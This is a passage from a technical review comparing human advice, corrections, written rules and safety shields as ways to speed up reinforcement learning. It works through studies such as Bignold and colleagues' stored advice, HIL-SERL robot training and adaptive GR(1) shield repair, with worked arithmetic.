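ψ starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode. If that means five percentage points, the learner stops using stored advice from the seventeenth episode. (If each episode instead removed a twentieth of what was left, ψ would still be 35% by then.)

Suppose the stored advice for some state is "left", but the learner has already found that the correct action is "right". It has three actions and explores at random 10% of the time, so without the advice it would pick "left" in 3.3% of visits. In the first episode ψ, the probability of following the advice, is 80%, so the learner goes left with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.033, or about 81%. In the ninth episode ψ is 40% and the probability of going left is 42%. From the seventeenth episode ψ is zero and the probability is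 3.3%.

The learner can discover the better action because it uses its own policy in the remaining visits. *Similarity metrics for Different Market Scenarios in Abides* (2021) explains that the technique needs an algorithm that can learn one policy while executing another. This study uses Q-learning, which can do that.

*Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) describes Fernández and Veloso's original version as shifting from the old policy to ordinary learning within an episode. This gives more weight to advice about states near the start of the episode, whereas the version in Bignold and colleagues' study weights every state's advice equally within an episode.

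Letting the learner's reliance on stored advice fade made a large difference on the hill-climbing car. A learner that followed its stored advice whenever it had any did well for a few episodes, then got worse as wrong recommendations accumulated, until the car could no longer build up enough speed. The advisor was right about 95% of the time, so only about 13 of roughly 255 stored recommendations would have been wrong. The learner whose reliance faded stayed ahead of both this learner and one with no advisor.

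### What storing advice saved

For this test, Bignold and colleagues divided the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each, which gives 400 states. Their realistic advisors had the accuracy and response rates of the students in the earlier human trial, and their poor advisors had half those rates. The ideal advisors were always right and always available. When the learner stored advice, the advisor gave it only once for each state, or once for each action in each state if the advice was a judgement.

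| Simulated advisor | Accuracy | Steps with a response, if available | Interactions, advice used once | Interactions, advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, ideal | 100% | 100% | 54,083 | 253 |
| Recommendations, realistic | 94.9% | 47.3% | 134,590 | 255 |
| Recommendations, poor | 47.4% | 23.7% | 193,170 | 63 |
| Judgements, ideal | 100% | 100% | 58,355 | 668 |
| Judgements, realistic | 48.5% | 26.9% | 486,503 | 117 |
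| Judgements, poor | 24.2% | 13.4% | 500,499 | 47 |

When a realistic advisor gave recommendations, storing them cut the number of interactions from 134,590 to 255, and the learner solved the task almost immediately. At half a second per interaction, giving the recommendations would take about two minutes instead of 19 hours.

The saving is real but inflated. The advisor whose advice the learner used only once kept advising at the same rate for the whole run, long after there was anything left to teach. A person would have stopped. (The percentages printed beside these counts should be ignored. They give 255 interactions as 0.01% of all steps, which would mean about 2.5 million steps, while the slower learner without storage took about 284,000.)

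Storing the judgements also helped when they were realistic, even though more than half of them were wrong. The learner that stored them found the best policy and learned faster than a learner with no advisor, while the learner that used each judgement once never found the best policy. Bignold and colleagues attribute this partly to fading, which let the learner eventually disregard the errors.

### When stored advice does harm

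The learner did worse when it stored the poor advisor's recommendations than when it used each one once. The advisor was wrong slightly more often than right. Without storage, the learner received a wrong recommendation on about 12% of its steps (0.237 × 0.526) and might receive a right one on a later visit to the same state. With storage, it at first reused a wrong recommendation on 80% of its visits to that state, and the advisor had no chance to correct it.

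The counts of 63 and 47 for poor advisors therefore don't show efficiency. An advisor who speaks once per state has no more advice to give when the learner keeps returning to the same few states, as a car that can't escape the valley probably does. With poor judgements, the learner failed to solve the task whether it stored them or not.

A little correct advice can also hurt a learner. One advisor gave advice only at the bottom of the valley, between positions −0.63 and −0.43. The learner ended up with a worse policy than one that had no advice, whether the advice came as separate recommendations or as rules. Bignold and colleagues think the learner's reliance on the advice faded too slowly. They did not test other rates, and the explanation is a little odd, because the advice for those states was in principle correct.

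### Two rules in place of 254 recommendations

In the main comparison, advisors with the same knowledge gave it either as recommendations for single states or as ripple-down rules. The comparison also used a second task, in which a simulated car earns a reward equal to its current speed at each step and loses 100 points for a collision. The car has eight sensors, which detect whether an obstacle is present but not how far away it is. Combined with nine possible speeds, they give 2,304 states. The advisor knew only to turn left when there was an obstacle on the right and to turn right when there was one on the left. This advice is useful but not optimal, because it ignores speed and sometimes steers the car away from an obstacle that it should stay close to.

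| Task | What the advisor knew about | Recommendations | Rules | Recommendations per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | Every state | 254 | 2 | 127 |
| | Left slope | 227 | 3 | 76 |
| | Lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 | 46 |
| | Bottom of valley | 45 | 3 | 15 |
| Driving | Obstacles on one side | 232 | 2 | 116 |

On both tasks, learners given the same knowledge performed about equally well whether they received it case by case or as rules. In the driving task, both advised learners also did better than the one without an advisor.

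The counts for the left slope and its lower half look too high. The learner was supposed to accept only one recommendation per state, and with positions divided into ranges of 0.09, at most 160 states lie on the left slope and at most 100 on its lower half. The other rows don't have this problem.

The researchers wrote a set of two rules, so the number of rules is not really a finding. Each simulated advisor started with a finished set and released a rule when it applied and the learner was about to act against it. A person would have to think of the rules and might need several attempts, as in the tree above. The study does show that a learner can do as well with two good rules as with a few hundred separate recommendations, at least on tasks this simple.

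The number of recommendations is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how finely the designer divides the states. Dividing position and velocity into 40 ranges each, instead of 20, would give the car 1,600 states. The advisor might then have to give around a thousand recommendations, though the same two rules would still be enough.

### How long a rule may take

Bignold and colleagues did not measure the time or thought that a rule takes, and they expect it to take more of both than a recommendation. The counts do give a break-even point. If a recommendation takes t seconds and a rule takes R seconds, rules save time as long as

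2 × R < 254 × t

so a rule may take up to 127 times as long as a recommendation. At half a second per recommendation, the pace of the human trial, that is 64 seconds. For the advisor who knows only the bottom of the valley, the limit is 15 times as long, or 7.5 seconds.

Medical laboratories give some idea of how long people take to write a rule. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes pathologists who, after a few days' training, write rules for commenting on test results. Their median time per rule is a minute or two, according to the company that sells the software. One system grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. The pathologists spent about 28 hours on its rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which also averages roughly two minutes per rule at most.

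At that pace, two rules would take two to four minutes and 254 recommendations at half a second each would take just over two minutes, so the rules would no longer save time. The comparison is rough. A rule for the car should be quicker to write, because the car has only a position and a velocity, while laboratory reports contain up to about 20 results. But the laboratory figure leaves out some of the thinking time, because a pathologist has usually spotted the reason for a new rule before starting to enter it.

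The time an advisor spends watching probably matters more. An advisor who gives recommendations state by state has to stay until the learner has visited every state that needs one, and some come up rarely. The two rules for the car become relevant as soon as it has rolled in both directions, which takes a few dozen steps. An advisor who is confident that the rules are enough could then leave. The study counted only interactions, so it didn't measure the watching time saved.

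### What this means for rules written in advance

The simulated advisors' rules existed before training and never changed. Giving the learner both rules at the start would probably have made little difference in the hill-climbing car task, since the learner would have needed them almost immediately. To that extent, the results suggest that a few general rules written in advance could also replace hundreds of recommendations.

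However, a real person who writes rules in advance can't learn from the cases that come up later. In the three-rule tree, the advisor noticed the mistake in rule 2 because the car rolled left and the program showed two cases side by side. The history of one hospital system suggests that most rules are written in response to cases like these. The pathologist who built the system wrote about 200 rules before it went into routine use, and it ended up with about 2,000.

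Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, made a similar change to ActorSim, a program that decides which goals to pursue. In a simulated city-wide disaster, it sends fire, ambulance and police crews to different sites. Developers used to write all its rules by hand. Now a trainer who disagrees with a decision takes over and shows the correct one, and the program builds a ripple-down rule from the correction. The new version could handle about ten times as many goals. This is encouraging for rules prompted by cases, but ActorSim is not a reinforcement learner, and comparing two versions of a program doesn't isolate the effect of when people wrote the rules.

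Bignold and colleagues' rules were also only suggestions, which the learner ignored a fifth of the time at first and more often later. That suits advice on how to score well, but a learner must always follow a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. The study therefore provides no evidence about shields, or about whether people can write a complete safety specification before training.

### Letting the program decide how far advice reaches

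A rule saves repetition because the advisor states where it applies. A program can also try to infer where advice applies. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, compared ways of reusing stored recommendations on four simulated control tasks, with trained networks as advisors. When reuse required an exact state match, the learner reused stored advice only 18 times on average in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It never reused advice with a four-legged robot, because the robot's 105 measurements never took exactly the same values twice.

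An older method sorts states into a few clusters and reuses advice anywhere in the same cluster. With the four-legged robot, the learner reused advice about 142,000 times, but there were only two clusters, so it could easily apply advice to a state that needed a different action. Liang and Cruz instead trained a network to recognize situations in which the teacher acts similarly. The learner finds the five stored situations most similar to the current one and takes a vote among their actions, or averages them if they are continuous.

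This sped up early learning on all four tasks. Later in training, the averaged advice could hold the learner back on tasks with continuous actions, and the method remained sensitive to an advisor who was wrong 10% of the time. Training the network also takes many examples of the teacher's actions. A program can supply these easily, but collecting them from a person could use up the attention the method is supposed to save.

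### Asking for the reason as well as the action

In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025), the expert decides where advice applies, but the learner chooses when to request it. The method, RAEL, describes each state as a list of facts about objects. After each round of training, it finds the state in which the learner's choice of action is most uncertain and queries the expert about it. The expert names an action and can also mark which facts justify it. The learner stores the advice and follows it with a probability that can fall over time, as in Bignold and colleagues' study.

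In the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, the learner might ask about a state described by eight facts. Two divers are visible, the submarine is below and to the right of both, it faces left, and oxygen is low. The expert recommends going up and marks only the low oxygen as relevant. The learner then goes up whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. Without the mark, it would apply the advice only when all eight facts held.

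The experiments allowed three questions in *Kangaroo*, a game of climbing ladders, and five in Seaquest. Golivand and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write a set of essential rules for each game and checked how many the learned policy satisfied:

| Advice | *Kangaroo*, with a monkey to avoid | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Action only | 75% | 44% |
| Action and reason | 100% | 75% |

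Adding the reason also raised the average score after 300,000 steps, from 51 to 55 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 110 in Seaquest. The evidence is thin. This version of Kangaroo had only four reference rules, so the gap between 75% and 100% is a single rule, and the researchers had removed hazards such as thrown coconuts and missiles from the games. But the Seaquest gap is large, and giving the reason takes the expert little extra effort once they are already looking at the state.

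Advice written in a formal language can still be specific to one case. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, advisors also write in a small formal language, but a typical statement is that one particular cell of a grid is probably not beneficial. The language lets advisors express doubt, so an opinion they are unsure about can count for less from the start. Bignold and colleagues' learner, by contrast, gave all stored advice the same initial weight.

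Golivand and colleagues also tried giving advice before training, and the timing seemed to matter. In a version of Kangaroo without threats, they told the learner to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the estimated value of going up. The learner began climbing down so that it could climb up again. The inflated value caused this, just as the step bonus kept a robot away from its goal. A rule that only selected the action would not have created this incentive.

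The harm hardly shows in the final policies, though. With advance advice alone, the learner still satisfied all three reference rules for that version, and it missed one only when the researchers combined the advice with extra rewards. With the monkey present, the learner satisfied only one of four reference rules with advance advice, no better than with no advice, but three or four with advice on request. That favours advice on request, but the expert who answered the learner's questions could also give different advice about the states where the learner was struggling, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better timing from that of better content.

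## How many trials each source saves

A reinforcement learner spends much of its training trying useless actions. Both corrections and rules reduce this waste, corrections by supplying good actions in the states the learner reaches and rules by limiting the actions it can try.

### Finding a ten-step path by chance

Suppose a learner has four actions at every step and only one sequence of ten actions leads to the goal. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so the learner can do no better than choose at random until it first gets there. Its chance of picking the right sequence is 1 in 4¹⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. If a rule correctly removes two of the four actions at every step, the average falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 attempts.

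Most rules reduce the number of attempts by far less than this factor of a thousand. A rule that removes one action at every step leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts, about 18 times fewer. Safety rules often apply only near a hazard. If a rule removes two actions at two of the ten steps, the learner needs 4⁸ × 2² = 262,144 attempts, only four times fewer. If a rule removes the correct action at even one step, the learner never reaches the goal.

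A person who corrects every wrong action gets the learner to the goal on its first attempt. The learner's random choices are wrong three times in four, so this takes seven or eight corrections. This first success gives the learner a reward to learn from, though it hasn't mastered the path yet.

Real tasks are usually easier than this, because many sequences succeed or partial progress also earns reward. Supervision saves fewer trials on these easier tasks.

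### Why copying alone can go wrong

A person could also demonstrate the path and leave, which takes less time than watching the learner train. But demonstrations cover only the states an expert reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much this can matter.

Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. A learner copies an expert, and ε is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

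T² × ε

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss on a 100-step task can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A 1% error rate can lead to 100 mistakes in 100 steps. Suppose the learner always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly in the states the expert visits at the other 99 steps. Its average error is 1%. But the first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and it may then get every later step wrong. In a less extreme case, the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers once it does, so it makes about 37 mistakes on average.

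The result is much better if the learner has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

u × T × ε

If the expert needs only one step to repair a mistake, u is 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the expert needs five steps, the bound is 5. Doubling the task's length doubles this bound if u stays the same, but quadruples the bound for plain copying.

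The argument depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake, so corrections help most with mistakes that someone can still repair. If a robot drops a part where nobody can reach it, u may be as large as 100, and the bound is 100 again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case their bound is no better than the one for copying.

DAgger lowers the error rate in rounds. The expert first performs the task, and a program trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. The policy then runs, the expert gives the right action for every state it reached, and the program retrains on all the data so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies has an error rate close to the lowest that any available policy could achieve on the collected states. The proof assumes unlimited attempts in each round and a strongly convex measure of error,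 a condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

It also assumes a patient expert. A hundred rounds with one 100-step attempt each would already require 10,000 labelled actions.

The theorem bounds the mistakes of an imitation learner, not the number of trials a reinforcement learner needs, since a reinforcement learner can also improve from rewards in states where nobody has shown it what to do. The theorem also explains why a correction in a state the learner reached on its own can help more than another demonstration.

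### HIL-SERL, the reference case for robots

The best-known evidence that corrections work on physical robots comes from HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, released as a preprint and later published in *Science Robotics*. Training a robot on a new task takes three steps:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A program trains a classifier on them, and the classifier then gives the robot a reward only when the task is complete.
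2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.

Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn that repeatedly steering the robot through long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, makes it overestimate the value of its actions.

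The test tasks were unusually hard. One or two robot arms inserted memory cards and cables into a computer motherboard, assembled an IKEA shelf, fitted a car dashboard, threaded a timing belt over pulleys, and flipped an object in a pan. One robot learned to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Nearly all the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took six.

HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks, though the true failure rate on a task could still be as high as about 3%. Imitation learning averaged 49.7%. On ten of the tasks, it had the same number of training episodes as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections, so the amount of human help doesn't explain the gap. On the other two, Jenga and pan-flipping, live corrections are impractical, so imitation learning had only demonstrations. Without those two tasks, its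 average is 54%. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation learning, because reinforcement learning rewards speed while imitation learning reproduces the operator's hesitations.

Three tasks show what the corrections themselves contributed:

| Training method | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
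| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the memory-card and dashboard tasks, ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections. On pan-flipping, demonstrations were enough. This fits the theory above, because inserting a card requires constant adjustment, so the robot keeps reaching states that no demonstration covered. A flip is mostly one practised movement. The comparison reports final success rates, not the number of steps that corrections saved.

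The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. The operators' interventions were long at first and became short as the robots needed less help. Part of the decline occurred because the operators deliberately stepped in less as the success rate rose, but in the final tests, the robots could work alone. With imitation, the share of corrected steps did not fall consistently.

### What later systems have achieved

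In the later robot experiments, HIL-SERL usually scored between 58% and 84%. The tasks were different, and the amount of training may have been too. Luo and colleagues trained until the policy converged, while *UniIntervene++*, for example, gave all methods the same budget of robot interaction where possible. A fixed budget can end training before a method reaches the 100% it would eventually achieve.

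Several newer systems learn faster. *Residual* learning starts with an existing policy and learns adjustments to it. *Res-HIL* (2026) used this approach to fit pegs into holes and reached a high success rate earlier than HIL-SERL, with a smaller share of human control. HIL-SERL caught up later, so the gain was mostly in speed. A naive combination of human corrections and residual learning stayed below 25% success.

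Other systems start with a vision-language-action model, which can already produce roughly suitable movements. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that estimates progress from camera images supplied the rewards. The success rate on four physical tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help improved sample efficiency by a further 50%. If that means 50% more progress per episode, the robot would need about 133 episodes instead of 200.

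*EXPO-FT* (2026) also fine-tunes such a model with human corrections, and the operator's interventions fell to zero during training, as they did with HIL-SERL.

AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the human data needed by starting from one demonstration and then intervening automatically. On five of six tasks, it reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which started from 20 demonstrations and had a person correcting it.

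These savings depend on good corrections. *GAINS* (2026) notes that many methods assume reliable human feedback, while real interventions are often late or inconsistent. The problem is worse for humanoid robots, whose bodies and hands are hard to control remotely. *ROVE* (2026) warns that a robot that treats such corrections as expert behaviour can learn the operator's hesitation and errors. Its method therefore first learns to estimate which parts of the mixed data are worth following.

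### Explaining a judgement by marking the picture

A trainer can also save trials by giving more information with each signal. Suppose a learner drives past a stop sign and the trainer marks the action as bad. The learner can't tell whether the reason was the sign, a parked car or the colour of the sky. EXPAND, the method introduced in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021), also lets trainers mark the relevant parts of the image.

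The trainer watches a replay of a recent attempt, judges actions as good or bad, and marks what mattered. A program detects and tracks objects, so in a driving game the trainer only has to deselect the cars and lanes that don't matter. Each piece of feedback applies to the frames shown 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

A program then makes several copies of each image, blurring everything outside the marked regions by a different amount in each. (The printed formula blurs the marked regions instead, evidently by mistake.) The program trains the learner to give each action the same value in the blurred copies as in the original. It also trains the learner to match the trainer's judgement on every copy, so one signal provides several training examples.

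Training adjusts the learner's estimates of long-run reward to agree with the trainer's feedback. Suppose the estimate is 5.0 for turning left and 4.2 for turning right. If the trainer calls turning right good, the error is 0.8, and training shrinks the gap. If the trainer calls turning left bad, training lowers the estimate for turning left until it is below 4.2 by a set margin.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a small taxi game and four Atari games. Trained programs supplied the judgements, and hand-written code or simple rules chose the relevant regions. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy with 35% fewer environment steps than methods that used judgements alone. In Enduro, a driving game, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, a third fewer than the 120,000 an older method needed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than the same learner without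 the marked images.

Because the program asked for feedback at fixed intervals, a learner that needed 35% fewer steps automatically received 35% fewer signals.

People took part in only one test, on Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also marked the images and 2,405 when they did not. If they used the full 30 minutes, each judgement took 0.89 seconds with marking and 0.75 seconds without, so marking added only about a fifth to the time. The learner also did clearly better with marking. This is good evidence that explaining a judgement can take little extra time, at least when software has already found the objects. But the 35% saving comes entirely from simulated trainers in two simple games.

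### Learning with and without a shield

A shield can save trials by removing actions, as in the ten-step path, and by preventing attempts from ending early. Suppose an untrained agent has a 5% chance of falling into lava at every step, and a fall ends the attempt. Only 8% of its attempts last 50 steps. If a shield reduces the chance to 0.1% per step, 95% last that long, so the agent has far more opportunities to reach a distant goal.

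*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares learners with and without shields in MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with built-in dangers. The shield allows only actions within a fixed risk threshold or, if there are none, the least risky ones. The results for each setting are averages of five training runs.

In one world, the learner crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south depending on the tilt of the tile. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. With a shield threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the learner earned high rewards early in training and had few falls. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

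In the other world, an adversary patrols the grid and the learner must reach the goal without being caught. Each step loses the learner 0.01 points, to discourage delay. With a threshold of zero, the shielded learner quickly found the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without the shield, the learner's reward stayed low, the adversary kept catching it, and it did not learn the task within the length of the experiment. The shield was designed for an adversary that always makes the worst possible move for the learner, but this one followed a fixed route, so even an overcautious shield can help a learner.

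Pranger and Könighofer present these results as learning curves and don't state how many steps were saved. The test also favours shields because the software generates the shield's model of the world directly from the code that defines the grid, so the model is exact and takes no human work. Pranger and Könighofer say that elsewhere the modelling can require considerable effort and expertise. Their tools are also limited to small state spaces.

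### When a shield slows learning or rules out the best policy

A shield rules out the best policy when the highest-scoring route involves a risk above the threshold. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, falling into lava loses 1 point, and rewards shrink by 1% per step. A short route takes 10 steps and includes one tile with a 2% risk of falling in. A safe route takes 30 steps. The short route is worth about 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.02 = 0.87 points, and the safe one 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. With a threshold of 1%, the shield blocks the risky tile, so the learner can't earn more than 0.74 points.

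That is the right outcome if a fall would destroy a robot, because a penalty of 1 point is then too small for the harm. If a fall only means starting again, the shield makes the learner worse with no benefit. The designer has to decide which case applies, because training can't determine this.

Even a shield that allows the best policy can waste steps. In the ten-step example, suppose the shield correctly blocks two of the four actions at each step. If the learner chooses only from the allowed actions, 1,024 attempts take 10,240 steps. If the learner chooses from all four and the shield replaces each blocked choice with "stand still", half the steps achieve nothing, and the same search takes about 20,480 steps. That is still far fewer than the roughly 10 million steps needed without a shield.

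Pranger and Könighofer note that replacing actions can also bias learning, because the learner sees the result of an action it didn't choose.

A shield may also have little effect on learning because the task is hard for reasons other than danger. A rule against hitting the table doesn't help a robot find the angle at which to insert a memory card. To learn that, the robot needs a better reward, a demonstration or a correction.

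### What a fair comparison has to count

A comparison of these savings should report environment steps, human signals and human hours, all for the same level of performance on the same task. Environment steps measure how much practice the learner needs, human signals measure how much information people provide, and human hours measure how much time they spend providing it.

Even within one experiment, training can take much longer than the number of steps suggests. HIL-SERL's robot took 32,000 steps to learn the memory-card task. At ten steps per second, that is 53 minutes of movement, but training took an hour and a half because it included resets, pauses and computation. The timing-belt task took 108,000 steps, or three hours of movement in six hours of training. A person had to reset the belt by hand after each attempt. Attempts lasted at most 200 steps, so there were at least 540 resets,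 none of which counts as a correction.

The share of steps under human control is a valid proxy for hands-on time only if every step takes equally long. *Res-HIL* confirms that this holds in its comparison. Time spent watching has to be recorded separately.

Preparation time also belongs in the total. *ReF-HIL* (2026) plots its results against active training time, which excludes pretraining, and each task starts with 20 demonstrations. That is a sensible way to show how quickly a robot improves once practice begins, but it doesn't show the total time required. For HIL-SERL, preparation adds little. Collecting examples for the classifier takes about five minutes, and recording 20 to 30 ten-second demonstrations takes another three to five, plus time for resets. For a shield, writing and testing the rules may take most of the human time.

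An invented example shows how the choice of measure can change the winner. Suppose a person spends 1.7 hours per task on demonstrations and corrections, while a set of rules takes six hours to write and test but works unchanged on similar tasks:

| | Corrections | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps per task | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Human signals | 20 demonstrations and 300 corrections per task | 12 rules in total |
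| Human hours for one task | 1.7 | 6 |
| Human hours for five similar tasks | 8.5 | 6 |

Corrections need fewer steps than the rules for any number of tasks, and fewer human hours for up to three tasks. For four or more tasks, the rules take fewer human hours, as long as nobody has to stand by while the robot trains. Corrections may still be the better choice if robot time is scarce.

Researchers should measure how well an agent performs without human help. A robot that a person rescues in every attempt may succeed 100% of the time during training and fail as soon as the person leaves. Luo and colleagues suspect that such rescues inflated the training curves for imitation.

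Researchers should also train each method several times, because one lucky run can make a method look better than it is. Testing a single trained policy in several batches, as ReF-HIL does, shows how reliable that policy is but not whether a second training run would produce one as good. When humans train the robot, repeated runs should involve different people, since an operator's skill affects the number of corrections and how much the robot learns from each one.

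## Complex tasks and changing conditions

A common argument for human supervision is that people, unlike rules, can adapt. A rule covers only what its author foresaw and what its program can measure, but a person can recognize a bad outcome without having defined it. For example, the hot-water tank's shield would let the tank supply cold water, which anyone using the tap would notice.

A person who notices a failure can write a new rule, and some programs now revise rules themselves. People also have limits that matter more as tasks become faster and longer.

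### How fixed rules fail

The simplest failure is a missing case. In the Atari game *River Raid*, a fighter jet earns 80 points for shooting a fuel depot but refuels if it flies over the depot instead. In *Solving Complex Sequential Decision-Making Problems by Deep Reinforcement Learning with Heuristic Rules* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a learner shot the depots and ran out of fuel, and its average score stayed at or below about 5,000 points even after 100 million steps. A plateau like this, with attempts that keep ending the same way, is a sign of a missing case.

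After watching the game, the researchers wrote a rule for when the fuel level is below 60%. Under this rule, the learner loses 80 points for shooting a depot and earns 80 for flying over it. The learner then reached up to 8,000 points. The rule changes the reward without blocking any actions, and the evidence comes from one game. But it shows how human observation and written rules can work together. People spotted the problem, and their rule addressed it over tens of millions of steps, too many for anyone to watch.

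A rule can also depend on something the program can't reliably detect in camera images. Suppose a robot must stop whenever a hand is within reach, and its image classifier misses the hand in 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, a hand that stays in view for a minute appears in 600 frames, so the program misses it about six times. The video then shows breaches that are missing from the log. A trained program can also have larger gaps, such as the corner of the screen where the Road Runner blocker failed.

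Some rules are so strict that the learner can't do the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) tests a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The shield hands control to a simple backup controller whenever it can't confirm that the learner's action is safe, which happened at all 1,000 steps. The robot never fell and scored 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed upright, but earned nothing for moving forward. An override rate near 100% is the clearest symptom of this failure.

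Finally, there may be too many states to check. If a program divides each measurement into 20 ranges, the car in the valley has 20² = 400 states. Hopper has 11 measurements, which gives 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion. At a million states per second, a single pass through them would take six and a half years. The designer notices this problem when the computation doesn't finish. Merging states makes the computation faster, but the shield may then block harmless actions because it can't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

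### Repairing a specification when an assumption fails

A specification can also fail because the environment does something its author ruled out. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a mine pump as an example. The pump prevents flooding, but running it in methane could cause an explosion. The controller has two rules:

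- G(high water → X pump on)
- G(methane → X pump off)

The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the rules, and the behaviour of an ordinary shield is undefined.

Their method repairs the specification at that moment. It uses a logical form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which separates *assumptions* about the environment from *guarantees* about the system. GR(1) can also express goals that the system must keep reaching, such as clearing high water. The shield doesn't force the learner to reach these goals, but it blocks actions that would make them unreachable. The repair has five steps:

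1. A checker compares each change in the environment with the assumptions. If an assumption fails, the checker pauses the learner.
2. A second program weakens the assumptions until they allow the recorded events. For the pump, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. This program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit examples.
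3. A third program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. For the pump, none could.
4. The third program then works out how the environment could force a breach. The second program uses this as an example and weakens the guarantees until a controller can meet them. The first pump rule becomes G((high water ∧ no methane) → X pump on).
5. The third program builds a new shield from the repaired specification, and the learner continues.

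Choosing which guarantee to weaken in step 4 requires human judgement, because weakening either the methane rule or the pumping rule would remove the conflict. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they consider it more dangerous to pump when methane is present.

They tested the method by training learners in environments where the assumptions held and then moving them to environments where the assumptions did not hold. In the pump task, water arrived in bursts and the price of electricity varied, so pumping when electricity was cheap saved money. During the test, methane and high water could occur together.

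The other task was a modified version of the submarine game *Seaquest*. The specification was written for a submarine that uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater and rises four units of depth per step. In the test, the submarine used two units of oxygen per step once its supply fell to 48. Surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps, so 30 units of oxygen would be enough at the assumed rate. At the faster rate, they last 15 steps, and the submarine runs out of oxygen at a depth of 32.

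| Task | Supervision | Kept the rules in training | Kept the rules in the test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | None | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| | Fixed shield, original specification | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| | Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| *Seaquest* | None | 19% | 0% | 0 |
| | Fixed shield, original specification | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| | Fixed shield, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | 76 |
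| | Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |

The researchers judged the pump runs by the repaired rules and the Seaquest runs only by whether the oxygen ran out. The pump results are averages over ten training runs, and the Seaquest results are averages over five.

The adaptive shield clearly beat the fixed shield built on the wrong assumption. But in Seaquest, a fixed shield with the correct oxygen model did just as well, since the 17-point difference in reward is well within the noise. The wrong assumption therefore caused the failure, and a designer who had foreseen faster oxygen use would not have needed the repair. Similarly, the fixed pump shield let the learner's action through whenever the rules conflicted, but it would have kept the pump off if the designer had given the methane rule priority from the start.

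Learning is still useful within the repaired rules. A fixed controller with no learning obeyed the repaired pump rules throughout the test but scored only −1,018, because it couldn't take advantage of cheap electricity.

The repair only weakens assumptions and guarantees, which limits how far it can adapt. It can't add a rule that nobody wrote, such as a minimum temperature for the tank. The shield itself can still become stricter, as in Seaquest, where faster oxygen use makes more positions unsafe. The repair also seems to depend on the designer's choice of variables. In the Seaquest repair log, the program removed an assumption that a variable named "faster_rate" would stay false, so the specification could already express the change that the repair had to discover.

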